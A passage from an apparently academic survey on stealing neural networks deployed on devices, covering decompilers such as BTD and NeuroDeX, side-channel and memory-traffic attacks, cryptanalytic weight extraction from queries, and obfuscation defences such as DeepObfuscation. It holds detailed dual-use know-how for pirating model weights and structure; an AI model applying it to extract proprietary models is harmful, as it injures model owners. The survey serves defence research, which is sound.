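| VGG16 | 38 of 60 | 93.16% | 90.59% |
| ResNet20 | 49 of 72 | 91.65% | 83.92% |
| MobileNet | 66 of 91 | 83.16% | 75.00% |

VGG16 lost the largest share of its layers but only 2.57 percentage points of accuracy, so the number of missing layers is a poor measure of a stolen design's value. Some of the missing layers were dropout layers, which matter only in training. The copies also had the advantage of the original training settings, which a structure pirate normally lacks. However, a man-at-the-end attacker would usually have the rest of the package too, and could read the number of repetitions from the list of connections.

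BTD can recover much larger networks than DnD's test models. Liu and colleagues tested it on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, and it recovered all of them from programs compiled with Glow and more than 99.9% from those compiled with TVM. A complete record of one convolution layer's execution can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so BTD analyses only one pass of the outermost loop and keeps only the instructions that affect the output. BTD took a total of 60 hours to process all 65 programs.

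All six of BTD's failures were on versions of ResNet18. In three of them, the compiler had inserted code that rearranged the input before a convolution, which made BTD miscalculate the kernel size. An automatic check found these errors, because the calculated dimensions weren't whole numbers, and repaired them. In the other three, TVM had stored about 73,000 weights of one layer in an order that BTD's rules didn't cover. Liu and colleagues repaired these errors using the original model. A thief wouldn't have that model, but would notice the error because the copy and the original program would give different answers to the same input.

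BTD only works on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, while most phones use Arm chips. According to *NeuroDeX*, it also depends heavily on the compiler version. In BTD's training data, 57.9% of the TVM code also appeared in the test data. *NeuroDeX* removed the overlap and retrained BTD's classifier, which then labelled between 55% and 80% of functions correctly, depending on the compiler and version. This test was run by the makers of a competing tool and covers only the first step, labelling functions. Once they corrected the labels, BTD's networks matched the originals again.

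### Language models as decompilers

NeuroDeX replaces BTD's classifier with a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It first uses the sizes of a function's arrays to narrow down the possible layer types. For instance, if the input and output have the same size, the layer may be a ReLU but not a flattening layer. NeuroDeX then gives GPT-4o the output of Ghidra and asks it to choose among the remaining types. The prompt is a few lines long, and the model needs no special training.

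The tool correctly identified 99.22% of the functions in TVM programs and 97.62% of those in Glow programs. Some of its mistakes were arithmetic. An average-pooling layer with a 13-by-13 window multiplies a sum by 1/169, or about 0.0059, and the model once gave the window size as 17 instead of 13. The tool is also faster than BTD, taking about two minutes rather than forty to recognise the layers and their settings in ResNet18 compiled with Glow.

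The choice of language model mattered a lot for Glow, whose code doesn't contain the array sizes. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 identified at least 96% of Glow's functions in each of three networks, while the smaller GPT-4o mini identified 31% to 37%. These models are all old now, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, which would also reduce the expertise a thief needs.

*Decaf* (2026) warns that language models decompile ordinary software with no guarantee that the resulting code will behave like the original, or run at all. This is less of a problem for neural networks, because the attacker can check each step against the values that the running program writes to memory. If the language model misidentifies a layer's activation function, the recovered layer's output will differ from those values. NeuroDeX finds and fixes some errors this way, but a few others still required someone to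 read the decompiled code.

Weights are harder to recover from quantised programs. A .tflite file stores the scale that converts each layer's integers back into decimals, but in a compiled program the scale may be combined with other constants, so the attacker knows each layer's weights only up to an unknown multiple. NeuroDeX keeps the recovered weights fixed and learns the multiples by comparing its copy's outputs with those of the original program. In the toy network, it would have to learn three multiples, one per layer, instead of 188 weights.

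On eight quantised programs, the copies gave the same top answer as the original for 72% of inputs on average. Agreement was at least 73% when the compiler had chosen a separate scale for each layer, but fell as low as 26.4% when it had used one scale for the whole network. Training a network with the same structure from random weights on the same 5,000 images gave at most 0.6% agreement. Even the worst copy is therefore a much better starting point than the structure alone, though *NeuroDeX* doesn't report how well these copies fine-tune for a new task.

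Huang and colleagues describe another learning-based tool, REDLC, which turns TVM programs back into networks that a thief can retrain. Large language models on phones avoid the problem of decompilation. *NeuroDeX* notes that in 2025 there was no mature way to compile them into self-contained programs, and that the engines that run them usually load the weights from a separate file.

DnD, BTD, LibSteal and NeuroDeX all assume that the owner hasn't obfuscated the compiled program. Owners can now try to obfuscate it, for example with the method in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026).

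### Secret formats and closed chips

These decompilers all analyse code compiled for one particular network. Many small devices instead combine a generic engine with a model file in the manufacturer's secret format. The engine's code reveals little about the network, and the file is hard to read. Other devices send most layers to a neural accelerator whose instructions the manufacturer doesn't publish.

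In *NEUROSCOPE*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) address both problems with a tool that records each layer's inputs and outputs and uses them, rather than the code, to infer what the layer does. If the output equals the input with every negative number replaced by zero, the layer is a ReLU. A convolution is harder to recognise, so they trained a model on many artificial examples to identify the type of layer and its settings.

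When an accelerator runs several layers together, an observer sees only what enters the first and leaves the last. But most engines also include code to run every layer on the main processor, in case the accelerator is missing or busy. Wu, Zou and colleagues prevent the engine from using the accelerator, so it runs the layers one at a time on the main processor. On three types of device, they recovered the structure of five networks, including two recurrent networks of a kind that DnD could not handle. The tool does not recover weights, and it fails on devices without the fallback code.

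### What physical signals reveal about structure

An attacker who can't read the program or the memory may still be able to measure the hardware while it runs. A *side channel* is a signal that a computation gives off unintentionally, such as its duration, power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. An attacker who can read the decompiled network has little reason to use one. Side channels matter when the weights are readable only inside a chip or inside a TEE, where physical attacks are a separate problem.

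The toy network shows why structure leaks so easily. Its first layer does 2 × 16 × 9 = 288 multiplications, the second 160 and the third 10. If each multiplication takes the same time, the time spent in each layer is proportional to these counts. Using six hidden units instead of five would change the last two counts to 192 and 12, but changing the weight stored as 54 to 55 would not affect any of the counts or times.

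The measurement needn't be accurate, either. Each hidden unit adds 32 multiplications to the second layer, so the count must be a multiple of 32. An attacker who knows the size of the first layer and measures anything between 150 and 170 can conclude there are five units. Real networks are similarly constrained, because designers choose sizes from a short list of round numbers and repeat the same blocks. The pattern is also the same in every run, so the attacker can average measurements from several runs to reduce noise.

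Cache timing works on processors where several programs share a *cache*, a small, fast memory. In Prime+Probe, the attacker's program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits while the network runs, and then times reading the data back. Slow reads mean that the network has pushed the attacker's data out, so it must have used memory addresses that map to that part of the cache. Repeated measurements show the timing of the network's loops, from which the attacker can estimate the loops' sizes.

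This technique can also expose compiled networks. Huang and colleagues describe *DeepCache*, an attack that infers the types of layers and their settings by exploiting the way compilers arrange a network's computations to suit the cache. They say that it also infers "optimized weights", but that its purpose is to steal the structure. Cache timing reveals which addresses a program uses, not the numbers stored there, so "optimized weights" probably refers to how the compiler arranged the weights.

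Power consumption also varies with the kind of layer, since a convolution keeps the arithmetic units busy while other layers mostly move data. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on phones by Liu and Wang, who recorded the power consumption of many public models and trained a predictor on the recordings. The predictor then inferred the structure of an unknown model from its power consumption alone, without malicious code on the phone. It probably works best on designs that resemble the public models.

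Electromagnetic probes can give more detail because an attacker can hold one over a particular part of the chip. Kurian and colleagues recovered the structure of networks on Google's Edge TPU. Their attack is the strongest of these results for phones and small devices because the chip is a commercial accelerator that does many multiplications at once.

### Why weights take many more measurements

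A weight has some effect on power consumption because chips tend to use slightly more power when they handle a number with more ones in binary. To find the toy network's weight of 54, an attacker can feed in known inputs, measure the power used during each multiplication, and test all 256 possible values of an 8-bit weight. For each value, the attacker predicts how many ones each product will contain, then keeps the value whose predictions best match the measurements.

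With an input of 3, a weight of 54 gives 162, which has three ones in binary, while a weight of 55 gives 165, which has four. With an input of 5, the products are 270 and 275, which both have four ones, so the attacker can't tell the two weights apart from that input alone and needs several. No input can separate 54 from 27 or 108 by the number of ones, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. To distinguish these weights, the attacker has to look at a later step, such as the running total to which the chip adds the product.

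The bigger obstacle is noise. If a single measurement has noise of size $\sigma$, the average of $N$ measurements has noise of size

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

If the effect of one weight is a hundredth of the noise, an attacker must average 10,000 measurements to bring the noise down to the size of the effect, and more to be sure of the weight. The same recordings can be used for several weights of a layer, as long as the chip processes those weights one after another. But to predict the products in the second layer, the attacker needs its inputs, which depend on the first layer's weights, so an error in those weights also spoils the recovery of later layers.

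An accelerator makes this much harder. Suppose a chip does 4,096 multiplications at once and each contributes equally to the variation in power. The correlation between the total power and any one product is then only $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, so the attacker needs roughly $64^2 = 4,096$ times as many measurements. In the first layer, the attacker can reduce that number by setting most of the input to zero. The attacker has less control over the inputs to deeper layers, because they come from the layers before them.

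In the survey by Potluri and Koushanfar, 64% of the work on hardware attacks and defences concerns chips that compute serially, though most commercial hardware for neural networks computes in parallel. Results on extracting weights from a simple microcontroller are therefore weak evidence about a recent phone, but they are relevant to sensors, wearables and other small devices. Microcontrollers are the chips whose weights are easiest to measure. Adding random numbers to the intermediate values would hide the correlation, but a review that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise found such countermeasures too demanding for these chips.

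### When memory traffic contains the weights

Memory traffic can reveal more than power or timing, depending on what the attacker sees. An accelerator with little memory of its own must fetch the weights from outside for each inference. If the chip doesn't encrypt them, anyone who can record the data on the connection gets the exact weights. Zhang, Wang and Wu cite an attack by Zhu and colleagues (2021) on PCIe, the connection between a computer's main processor and its graphics card. The attack recovered the whole network, and the copy was as accurate as the original.

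If the data is encrypted, an attacker may still see the addresses and the amount of traffic. Normally these reveal only the structure, such as how many weights a layer loads and which earlier output it reads. But some accelerators save time by not storing zeros, and then the amount of traffic also depends on the weights. Take a unit that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$$

with $w=-0.5$ and $b=1$. Its output is positive as long as $x$ is below 2 and zero from there on. An attacker who raises $x$ step by step sees the traffic drop at 2 and learns that $b$ is −2 times $w$. This gives the ratio of the two numbers but not their size. Hua, Zhang and Suh used memory traffic and timing in 2018 to recover a convolutional network's structure and to work out parameter values, as Zhang, Wang and Wu note.

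### Signals that permit only structure piracy

| What the attacker observes | What it usually reveals | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The compiled program, with its weights | Structure and weights | Both kinds of piracy |
| Only the library of layer functions | Most of the structure | Structure piracy |
| Cache timing, or total power consumption | Structure | Structure piracy |
| Electromagnetic radiation of an accelerator | Structure | Structure piracy |
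| Power consumption of a serial microcontroller | Structure, and weights after many measurements | Structure piracy, and parameter piracy with much more effort |
| Unencrypted memory traffic | Structure and weights | Both kinds of piracy |

Someone with a probe may therefore still recover a network's design even if the weights stay inside protected hardware. That matters mainly if the design is secret and was expensive to find.

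Liu and colleagues point out that someone who copies a network by recording its answers also usually needs to know its structure first, and a side channel can supply it. The layer sizes may also show which public model the owner started from. The attacker can then download that model's weights and fine-tune them on the recorded answers, without measuring any weights. The attacker still lacks the changes that the owner's training made.

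Side-channel attacks are also harder to carry out than the published accuracies suggest. An attacker has to prepare the measurements on a similar device, find the start of the inference in the recording, and account for the chip's other activity. Nayan and colleagues could reproduce few side-channel attacks. For most compiled models in ordinary apps, a thief would do better to dump and decompile the program, which needs no special equipment and also yields the weights.

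## What remains exposed even under perfect protection

Even perfect protection leaves a man-at-the-end attacker with black-box access, because the app has to return results to its user. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) therefore lists obfuscated models that anyone can obtain among the targets of its black-box attack, along with cloud services.

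### The ceiling and the floor

The *white-box ceiling* is the accuracy a thief reaches with the unprotected model. The *black-box floor* is the best accuracy the thief can reach by querying the model without seeing inside it, with the help of whatever data and public models they have. If an attack on the protected model reaches accuracy $a$, the protection leaves open this share of the gap:

$$s=\frac{a-a_{\text{floor}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{floor}}}$$

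Suppose the ceiling is 90%, the floor is 60%, and an attack on the protected model reaches 66%. Then $s = 6/30 = 0.2$. A score of 0 means the thief gains nothing from having the protected model's files, and a score of 1 means the protection achieves nothing. The score is unreliable when the floor is close to the ceiling, because its denominator is small, but then there is little to protect.

The ceiling and the floor on a thief's accuracy both depend on what the thief wants the model for. A thief who wants it for its original task can copy an unprotected file whole, so the ceiling is the original's accuracy. For a new task, the ceiling is the accuracy reached by fine-tuning the stolen weights, such as the 77.94% that Xu and colleagues reached on STL10. Their 58.67% for training from random weights may be too low for the floor, since a thief could first train a surrogate on the app's answers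 and then fine-tune it. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* uses a measured black-box reference of this kind to judge masked weights.

### Copying a model from its answers

Attackers who copy a model through queries usually train a surrogate on its answers. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it, and found that most of the attack papers use this method. The surrogate can have a different design from the original, although knowing the original's design helps.

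How much the thief learns from each query depends on what the app returns. A label chosen from $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits of information, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation*. For ten classes that is about 3.3 bits. A full list of scores reveals more. For example, if a picture scores 0.51 for "cat" and 0.48 for "dog", the thief learns that it is close to the boundary between the two. An owner can reduce this exposure somewhat by returning only the label, as long as the scores never leave the protected part of the program.

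Thieves can also use *active learning*, which means choosing the queries that would improve the surrogate most, such as inputs for which its predictions are least certain. This matters less on a device, where each query takes little effort.

Oliynyk and colleagues found that the most prominent defences are monitoring and output perturbation. Monitoring means watching for suspicious patterns of queries, which rarely works on an offline device. Output perturbation means adding small errors to the answers, including those that legitimate users receive.

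### How the attacker's data moves the floor

The thief can have the model label any input, so the usual difficulty is finding suitable inputs. Training on more of them produces a better surrogate. When Ren and colleagues used eight times as many photographs to train a surrogate of a smile detector, its adversarial examples worked nearly four times as often.

A protection can look better or worse depending on the data budget its designers assume. In the earlier example, with a ceiling of 90% and a floor of 60%, suppose the thief has 500 pictures and reaches 75% by attacking the protected model. The score is 0.5. With 20,000 pictures, queries alone might give 80%. If a researcher compared the first attack with this second floor, the attack would seem to do worse than queries alone, and a protection that lets the thief close half the gap would look perfect. The attack and the floor therefore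 need to be measured with the same data, number of queries and computing time.

For CIFAR-10, the 1% limit in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* would allow the attacker fewer than 500 labelled pictures. So small a budget is plausible for a model trained on rare medical scans, but an attacker copying a classifier of everyday photographs can download a million pictures and let the app label them. Since an owner can't know in advance what data an attacker will have, measuring the floor for several budgets is more useful than measuring it for one.

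### Recovering weights from kinks in the output

For some small networks, queries reveal the weights themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov use the fact that a ReLU network is *piecewise linear*, which means that its output follows a straight line until some unit switches on or off. At that point the line has a kink. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+x_2-6)+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+1)$$

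An attacker who keeps $x_2$ at 0 and slowly raises $x_1$ finds a kink at $x_1=2$, where the first unit switches on. At the kink, the slope along $x_1$ jumps from 5 to 11, a change of 6, and the slope along $x_2$ jumps from −5 to −3, a change of 2. The second unit contributes the same to each slope on both sides of the kink, so it cancels out of these changes. The first unit's weights are therefore in the same ratio as the changes, 3 to 1. The unit's input is zero at the kink, so with weights of 3 and 1 its bias is −(3 × 2 + 1 × 0) = −6.

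The attacker now knows the numbers (3, 1, −6) up to a common factor, which could be negative. To find its sign, the attacker moves away from the kink in a direction that leaves the second unit unchanged, for example by changing both inputs equally. Raising both by 1 increases the output from 15 to 23, while lowering both by 1 leaves it at 15. The first unit is therefore on when the inputs rise, so the factor is positive.

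In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, computes its outputs, and treats them as the inputs to the second layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found that errors grow from layer to layer. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer's weights became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could make the third layer unrecoverable, so they added a step that refines each layer before moving on.

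The other obstacle was determining the sign of each unit's weight vector. When a layer has more units than inputs, there may be no direction that changes one unit alone. In that case, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs, which means $2^n$ attempts for $n$ units.

### Why the copy's weights can differ from the original's

Even a perfect attack of this kind can't recover the scale of a unit's weights. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$, divide its outgoing weight $v$ by $c$, and get the same function:

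$$v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)=\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)$$

With $c=2$, the first unit's incoming numbers become (6, 2, −12) and its outgoing weight becomes 1. For the input (4, 1), the unit contributes 2 × 7 = 14 before the change and 1 × 14 = 14 after it. The other unit stays the same.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) lists further changes to a network that no black-box attack can detect. Besides reordering units, one can merge two identical units or delete a unit whose output the next layer multiplies by zero. These changes give the owner little protection. The thief's version still gives the same answers, and the thief can fine-tune it, although training may behave a little differently because its steps depend on the scale of the weights.

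If the app returns only labels, even more versions of the network are indistinguishable. Biswas and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying all scores by the same positive number, doesn't change any label, so two networks can agree on every label and still have quite different weights in the last layer.

### How far exact recovery has come

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search over signs with a faster method. They nudge the input so that one unit changes a lot and the others little, then check whether the output responds more in one direction than in the other. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, where the search would have involved $2^{256}$ combinations for each layer, this method took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

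However, they assumed that the attacker already knew the weights apart from their signs. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out that the existing method for recovering the weights up to sign hardly worked beyond the third layer. They improved it and carried out the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight units each. In the larger of these networks, they recovered 99.90% of the weights that can affect the output, but for about a quarter of inputs the answer depended on at least one weight they had missed. With 16 units per layer, their attack stopped at the seventh layer.

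Other attacks need only labels. The boundary between two labels bends only where a unit switches on or off. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack that could in theory recover an equivalent network from labels, but its computing time grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced the time to polynomial under certain assumptions. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, attacked small convolutional networks using either labels or full scores.

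| Attack | Network | What the attacker sees | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | Scores | 3 million queries, under an hour |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 1.2 million parameters, eight hidden layers | Scores | 32 minutes, for the signs only |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | About 25,000 parameters, eight hidden layers | Scores | About 930 million queries, 19.5 hours |
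| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 100,000 parameters | Labels | Several hours on one processor core |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* | Nearly 1 million parameters, four hidden layers | Labels | Polynomial in the size of the network |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | Two convolutional layers and a few fully connected ones | Scores or labels | 1.5 million queries, under 3 minutes (with scores) |

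On a device that answers 10,000 queries a second, 930 million queries would take about 26 hours.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that label-only attacks have trouble with units that are on for almost every input. The attacker is unlikely to find the bend such a unit causes, but its weights still affect every later layer. In deeper networks, the number of queries needed to observe some units switching grew exponentially. Ito and colleagues proposed inferring the effect of these units from the next layer, which gives a copy that answers correctly as long as the units stay on.

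Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their attack read gradients and internal values that a real attacker who sees only labels wouldn't have. Even with this help, their copies of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. However, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up label-only attacks by several orders of magnitude, including on a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

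### Why most shipped models are still out of reach

The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's structure, can submit any input and sees the raw scores, and that the network computes with 64-bit numbers. It also needs the network to use ReLU or another activation function with sharp kinks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov consider only this last assumption fundamental, and later work has relaxed some of the others.

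Low numerical precision still hinders these attacks. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), they typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, and don't apply to the 16-bit convolutional models in that paper. Many models on phones use 8-bit integers, which should make the attacks harder still. Such a model rounds its intermediate results, so a tiny change to the input often doesn't change the output, and the attack then has no slope to measure.

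Many language models use smooth activation functions, which have no kinks, and their inputs are words, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. The attack by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues on commercial language models recovered only the last layer. For most models worth stealing, perfect protection would therefore still limit an attacker to the accuracy of a trained surrogate. But these obstacles are side effects of how engineers build models, not deliberate protections.

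### Queries need not reveal the structure

Even perfect protection leaves a model's behaviour exposed, but models with different structures can behave identically. If a network contains duplicate units, or units that never affect the output, an attacker cannot detect them through any number of queries. The model's owner can therefore hope to keep its design more secret than its behaviour.

In simple cases, queries do reveal a network's structure. Liu, Ma and colleagues worked out the exact design of every network they tested from where the recovered weights were zero. In the toy network's first layer, the non-zero weights would form 3-by-3 squares one pixel apart, with only two different sets of values. This pattern reveals the kernel size, the step and the number of kernels, much as the memory addresses in a compiled program do. In one test, finding the structure took 17 seconds and used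 about 214,000 of the 1.5 million queries that the attack needed anyway.

This works only when the attacker can recover the weights exactly. Training a surrogate to imitate the original model's outputs does not reveal the original's layers in comparable detail.

### What the theory of obfuscation rules out

An ideal obfuscator would limit every attacker to what they could learn by querying the model. Cryptographers call this *virtual black-box* obfuscation. Whatever someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, they could also compute by running it as a black box. In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for all programs.

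Barak and colleagues' proof uses two specially built programs. Program C contains two long secret strings. It returns the second when its input is the first, and zeros for any other input. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on the first secret string, and returns 1 if the result is the second string and 0 otherwise. Someone who has both programs, however scrambled, can give C to D and get 1. If C always returned zeros, D would return 0. Someone with only black-box access can't tell these cases apart without guessing the first string, which has $2^{128}$ possibilities if it is 128 bits long. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program, so anyone who has its code, even scrambled, can learn a fact about it that queries can't reveal.

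The theorem therefore rules out a universal obfuscator with the strongest guarantee, but it doesn't show that an attacker can deobfuscate every program, or any particular neural network. An image classifier doesn't take programs as input, so the theorem's construction doesn't apply to it directly. Researchers have since found virtual black-box obfuscators for a few simple kinds of program, such as one that checks a password. These results don't establish whether a useful one exists for neural networks. The theorem is narrower than the claim by Falcarin and colleagues that software protection has no solution under very general circumstances.

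*Indistinguishability obfuscation* has a weaker guarantee. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. A thief who had the two-unit network in this form couldn't tell whether the owner's first unit had the numbers (3, 1, −6) or (6, 2, −12). More usefully, the owner could pad equivalent structures to the same size to hide which one they had started from.

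This guarantee is also the best possible in one respect, since indistinguishability obfuscation can hide any secret that another obfuscator can. So if another method would limit attackers of a given network to querying it, indistinguishability obfuscation would too. But it doesn't ensure that the weights stay secret. If every program that computes the same function reveals some fact, the obfuscated program does too. The thief could also still run the whole program, or train a surrogate on its outputs.

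Obfuscating a neural network this way is impractical for now. The known constructions work on circuits of logic gates, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes hundreds of gates. The toy network's 458 multiplications alone would need more than 100,000 gates, far more than the small test programs researchers have obfuscated this way. A network of useful size would become much too large and slow for a phone.

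### Testing against an attacker who knows the protection

Without a proof, an owner must rely on tests, and tests against old attacks can mislead. In 2025, Kurian and Aysu proposed TraintoDefend, the first defence designed specifically to prevent exact weight recovery. It adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes pairs of units towards similar weights, in the hope that they will switch on and off together and make each other's kinks harder to distinguish. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

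Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that those attacks failed when sorting their measurements by unit. Units with similar weights often still switched separately, so the attacker could measure each kink. But the old rule assigned two measurements to the same unit if enough of their weight ratios agreed. Such a rule can mistake two units with weights of (3, 1, 4, 2) and (3, 1, 4, 5) for one, because three of the four numbers match.

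The new rule fits a single scale factor to all the weights and checks that the same factor fits the biases. This one change raised recovery of the first layer, up to scale and sign, from 0% to 100% in all six test networks. TraintoDefend had only exposed a weakness in one sorting rule, and an attacker who knew about the defence could fix that rule.

Rounding the outputs failed in a similar way. If an app rounds its scores to two decimals and the slope is 6, raising an input by 0.0001 changes the score by 0.0006, which usually disappears in the rounding, but raising it by 0.1 changes the score by 0.6, which is still visible. Wu, Liu and colleagues report that Noman and colleagues adapted the attack to take larger steps and recovered models despite the rounding.

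A convincing test therefore gives attackers a full description of the protection, except its secret keys, and lets them redesign their attack. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* applies this test to earlier ways of masking weights and breaks several. It also proposes an improved mask, but tests it only against the attack that broke the earlier ones, without adapting that attack to the new design. The paper acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the mask is secure against every attack.

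## Hiding the structure of a model

A model's owner can keep its design secret by replacing the network with a different one that gives nearly the same answers, so that the original design is no longer on the device. The owner can also keep the network and disguise it, but the design then stays secret only until someone works out how to undo the disguise.

### Replacing the structure with a shallow imitation

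DeepObfuscation, a method by Xu and colleagues, replaces an image network's feature extractor with a short, plain chain of convolutional layers. The owner does this after training the network and before shipping it. The method builds on *knowledge distillation*, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher).

Imitating a very deep network in one step may fail, so the method takes two rounds. DenseNet-121, for example, has four large blocks with 12, 24, 48 and 32 convolutional layers. In the first round, the owner deals with these blocks in order, starting with the one nearest the image. For each block, the owner:

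1. builds a small chain of layers with the same input and output sizes as the block;
2. inserts the chain into the network, freezes every other layer, and trains only the chain;
3. deletes the original block.

Because replacement starts at the image end of the network, later chains can correct some of the errors that earlier ones introduce. For DenseNet-121, the four chains have 3, 4, 2 and 2 layers, so 11 layers replace 116. The owner then fine-tunes the whole network on the labelled training data.

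This intermediate network still shows how many features the original blocks passed to one another, so in the second round the owner trains a single chain of five layers to imitate all 11 blocks at once. Anyone who opens the final model can see the size of the input image and the number of features that reach the classifier, but nothing else about the original feature extractor.

Each chain learns from two targets, the output of the part it replaces and the correct labels. In symbols, training minimises

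$$\lVert T(x)-S_w(x)\rVert+\alpha\,\lVert L_x-S'_w(x)\rVert$$

where $T(x)$ is the output of the original part for image $x$, $S_w(x)$ is the output of the chain with weights $w$, $L_x$ is the correct label, $S'_w(x)$ is the answer of the whole network with the chain in place, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The original part's output is the richer target, since a picture of a cat has one label but hundreds of feature values. The labels help because a shallow chain can't match every feature, and they steer it towards errors that leave the final answer unchanged. (Xu and colleagues write both differences inside one norm, although the two have different lengths. In their experiments they simply alternated between the targets.)

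### Why the match is only approximate

If a network contained nothing but convolutions, no training would be necessary, because a single layer could replace any sequence of them exactly. Take a one-dimensional image and a first layer with the kernel (1, 2, 1), followed by a second with the kernel (1, 3, 2). Each output of the second layer combines three neighbouring outputs of the first, and each of those combines three neighbouring pixels. Multiplying out gives

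$$z = x_1+5x_2+9x_3+7x_4+2x_5$$

which is one convolution with the kernel (1, 5, 9, 7, 2). In general, kernels of width $K_1$ and $K_2$ combine into one of width

$$K=K_1+(K_2-1)\,S$$

where $S$ is the stride of the first layer. Two 3-by-3 layers with stride 1 therefore equal one 5-by-5 layer, since 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. (Zeros added at the border between the two layers would spoil the match at the edges of the image.)

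The owner can also merge parallel branches. If a network adds the outputs of a kernel (1, 2, 1) and a one-pixel kernel (4), the owner can pad the smaller kernel with zeros to get (0, 4, 0), then add the two kernels to get (1, 6, 1).

A ReLU between two linear layers prevents them from being merged into a single linear layer. Suppose the first layer outputs −2 and 5 and the second adds them. The result is 3 without a ReLU in between and 5 with one. Flipping the sign of every pixel changes the first layer's outputs to 2 and −5, so the result becomes −3 without the ReLU and 2 with it. A single linear layer without biases must give opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so it cannot produce 5 for the original image and 2 for the flipped one.

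The owner can still use the merging rules to work out how much of the image each output depends on. In ResNet's block, each output depends on a 5-by-5 region, so Xu and colleagues suggest imitating the block with one 5-by-5 layer or two 3-by-3 layers. The owner then trains these layers to approximate the block. If the first round of training can't reach the original accuracy, the chains are probably too small, and the owner should add layers or channels.

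### Accuracy, size and speed

| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original | 90.83% | 90.94% | 90.14% |
| Accuracy, obfuscated | 90.92% | 91.04% | 90.31% |
| Size, original | 2.51 MB | 43.36 MB | 4.24 MB |
| Size, obfuscated | 2.49 MB | 11.38 MB | 4.21 MB |
| Time per image, original | 17.85 µs | 10.50 µs | 35.53 µs |
| Time per image, obfuscated | 7.01 µs | 5.17 µs | 5.52 µs |

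None of the networks lost accuracy, and all ran at least twice as fast. DenseNet's replacement was more than six times as fast, although it was nearly the same size.

These results may make the protection look more efficient than it is. CIFAR-10 is an easy test, and DenseNets can exceed 95% accuracy on it, so the originals that Xu and colleagues' shallow networks had to match were rather weak. They also measured speed on a desktop graphics card, which handles a few wide layers better than many narrow ones, so a phone may show a smaller gain. They concede that a network which is already compressed would be hard to obfuscate without extra overhead. Many networks on phones are compressed, so their owners would have to obfuscate them first and compress them afterwards.

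### How much a parameter thief still gains

Xu and colleagues hoped that a shallow network would also learn new tasks badly, which would deter parameter piracy. They fine-tuned all three obfuscated networks on CIFAR-100 and STL10, and accuracy fell by 1.5% to 6.3% relative to the originals. They call this an obvious decline. It looks much smaller beside what the thief would have had without the stolen weights:

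| | ResNet on STL10 | GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from random values | 58.67% | 58.49% |
| Fine-tuned from the obfuscated model | 75.97% | 63.59% |
| Fine-tuned from the original model | 78.86% | 66.5% |
| Share of the gain that survives | 86% | 64% |

For ResNet, the thief gains 78.86 − 58.67 = 20.19 percentage points from the original weights and 17.30 from the obfuscated ones, about 86% as much. For GoogLeNet, the thief gains 8.01 points from the original weights and 5.10 from the obfuscated ones, about 64% as much.

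These shares are rough because the from-scratch figures come from separate runs earlier in the paper, where the training settings may have differed. Those runs also included fine-tuning of the original weights, with slightly different results (77.94% and 67.95%). Using these instead changes the shares to 90% and 54%. Either way, a thief can still get most of ResNet's value and at least half of GoogLeNet's without any sophisticated technique.

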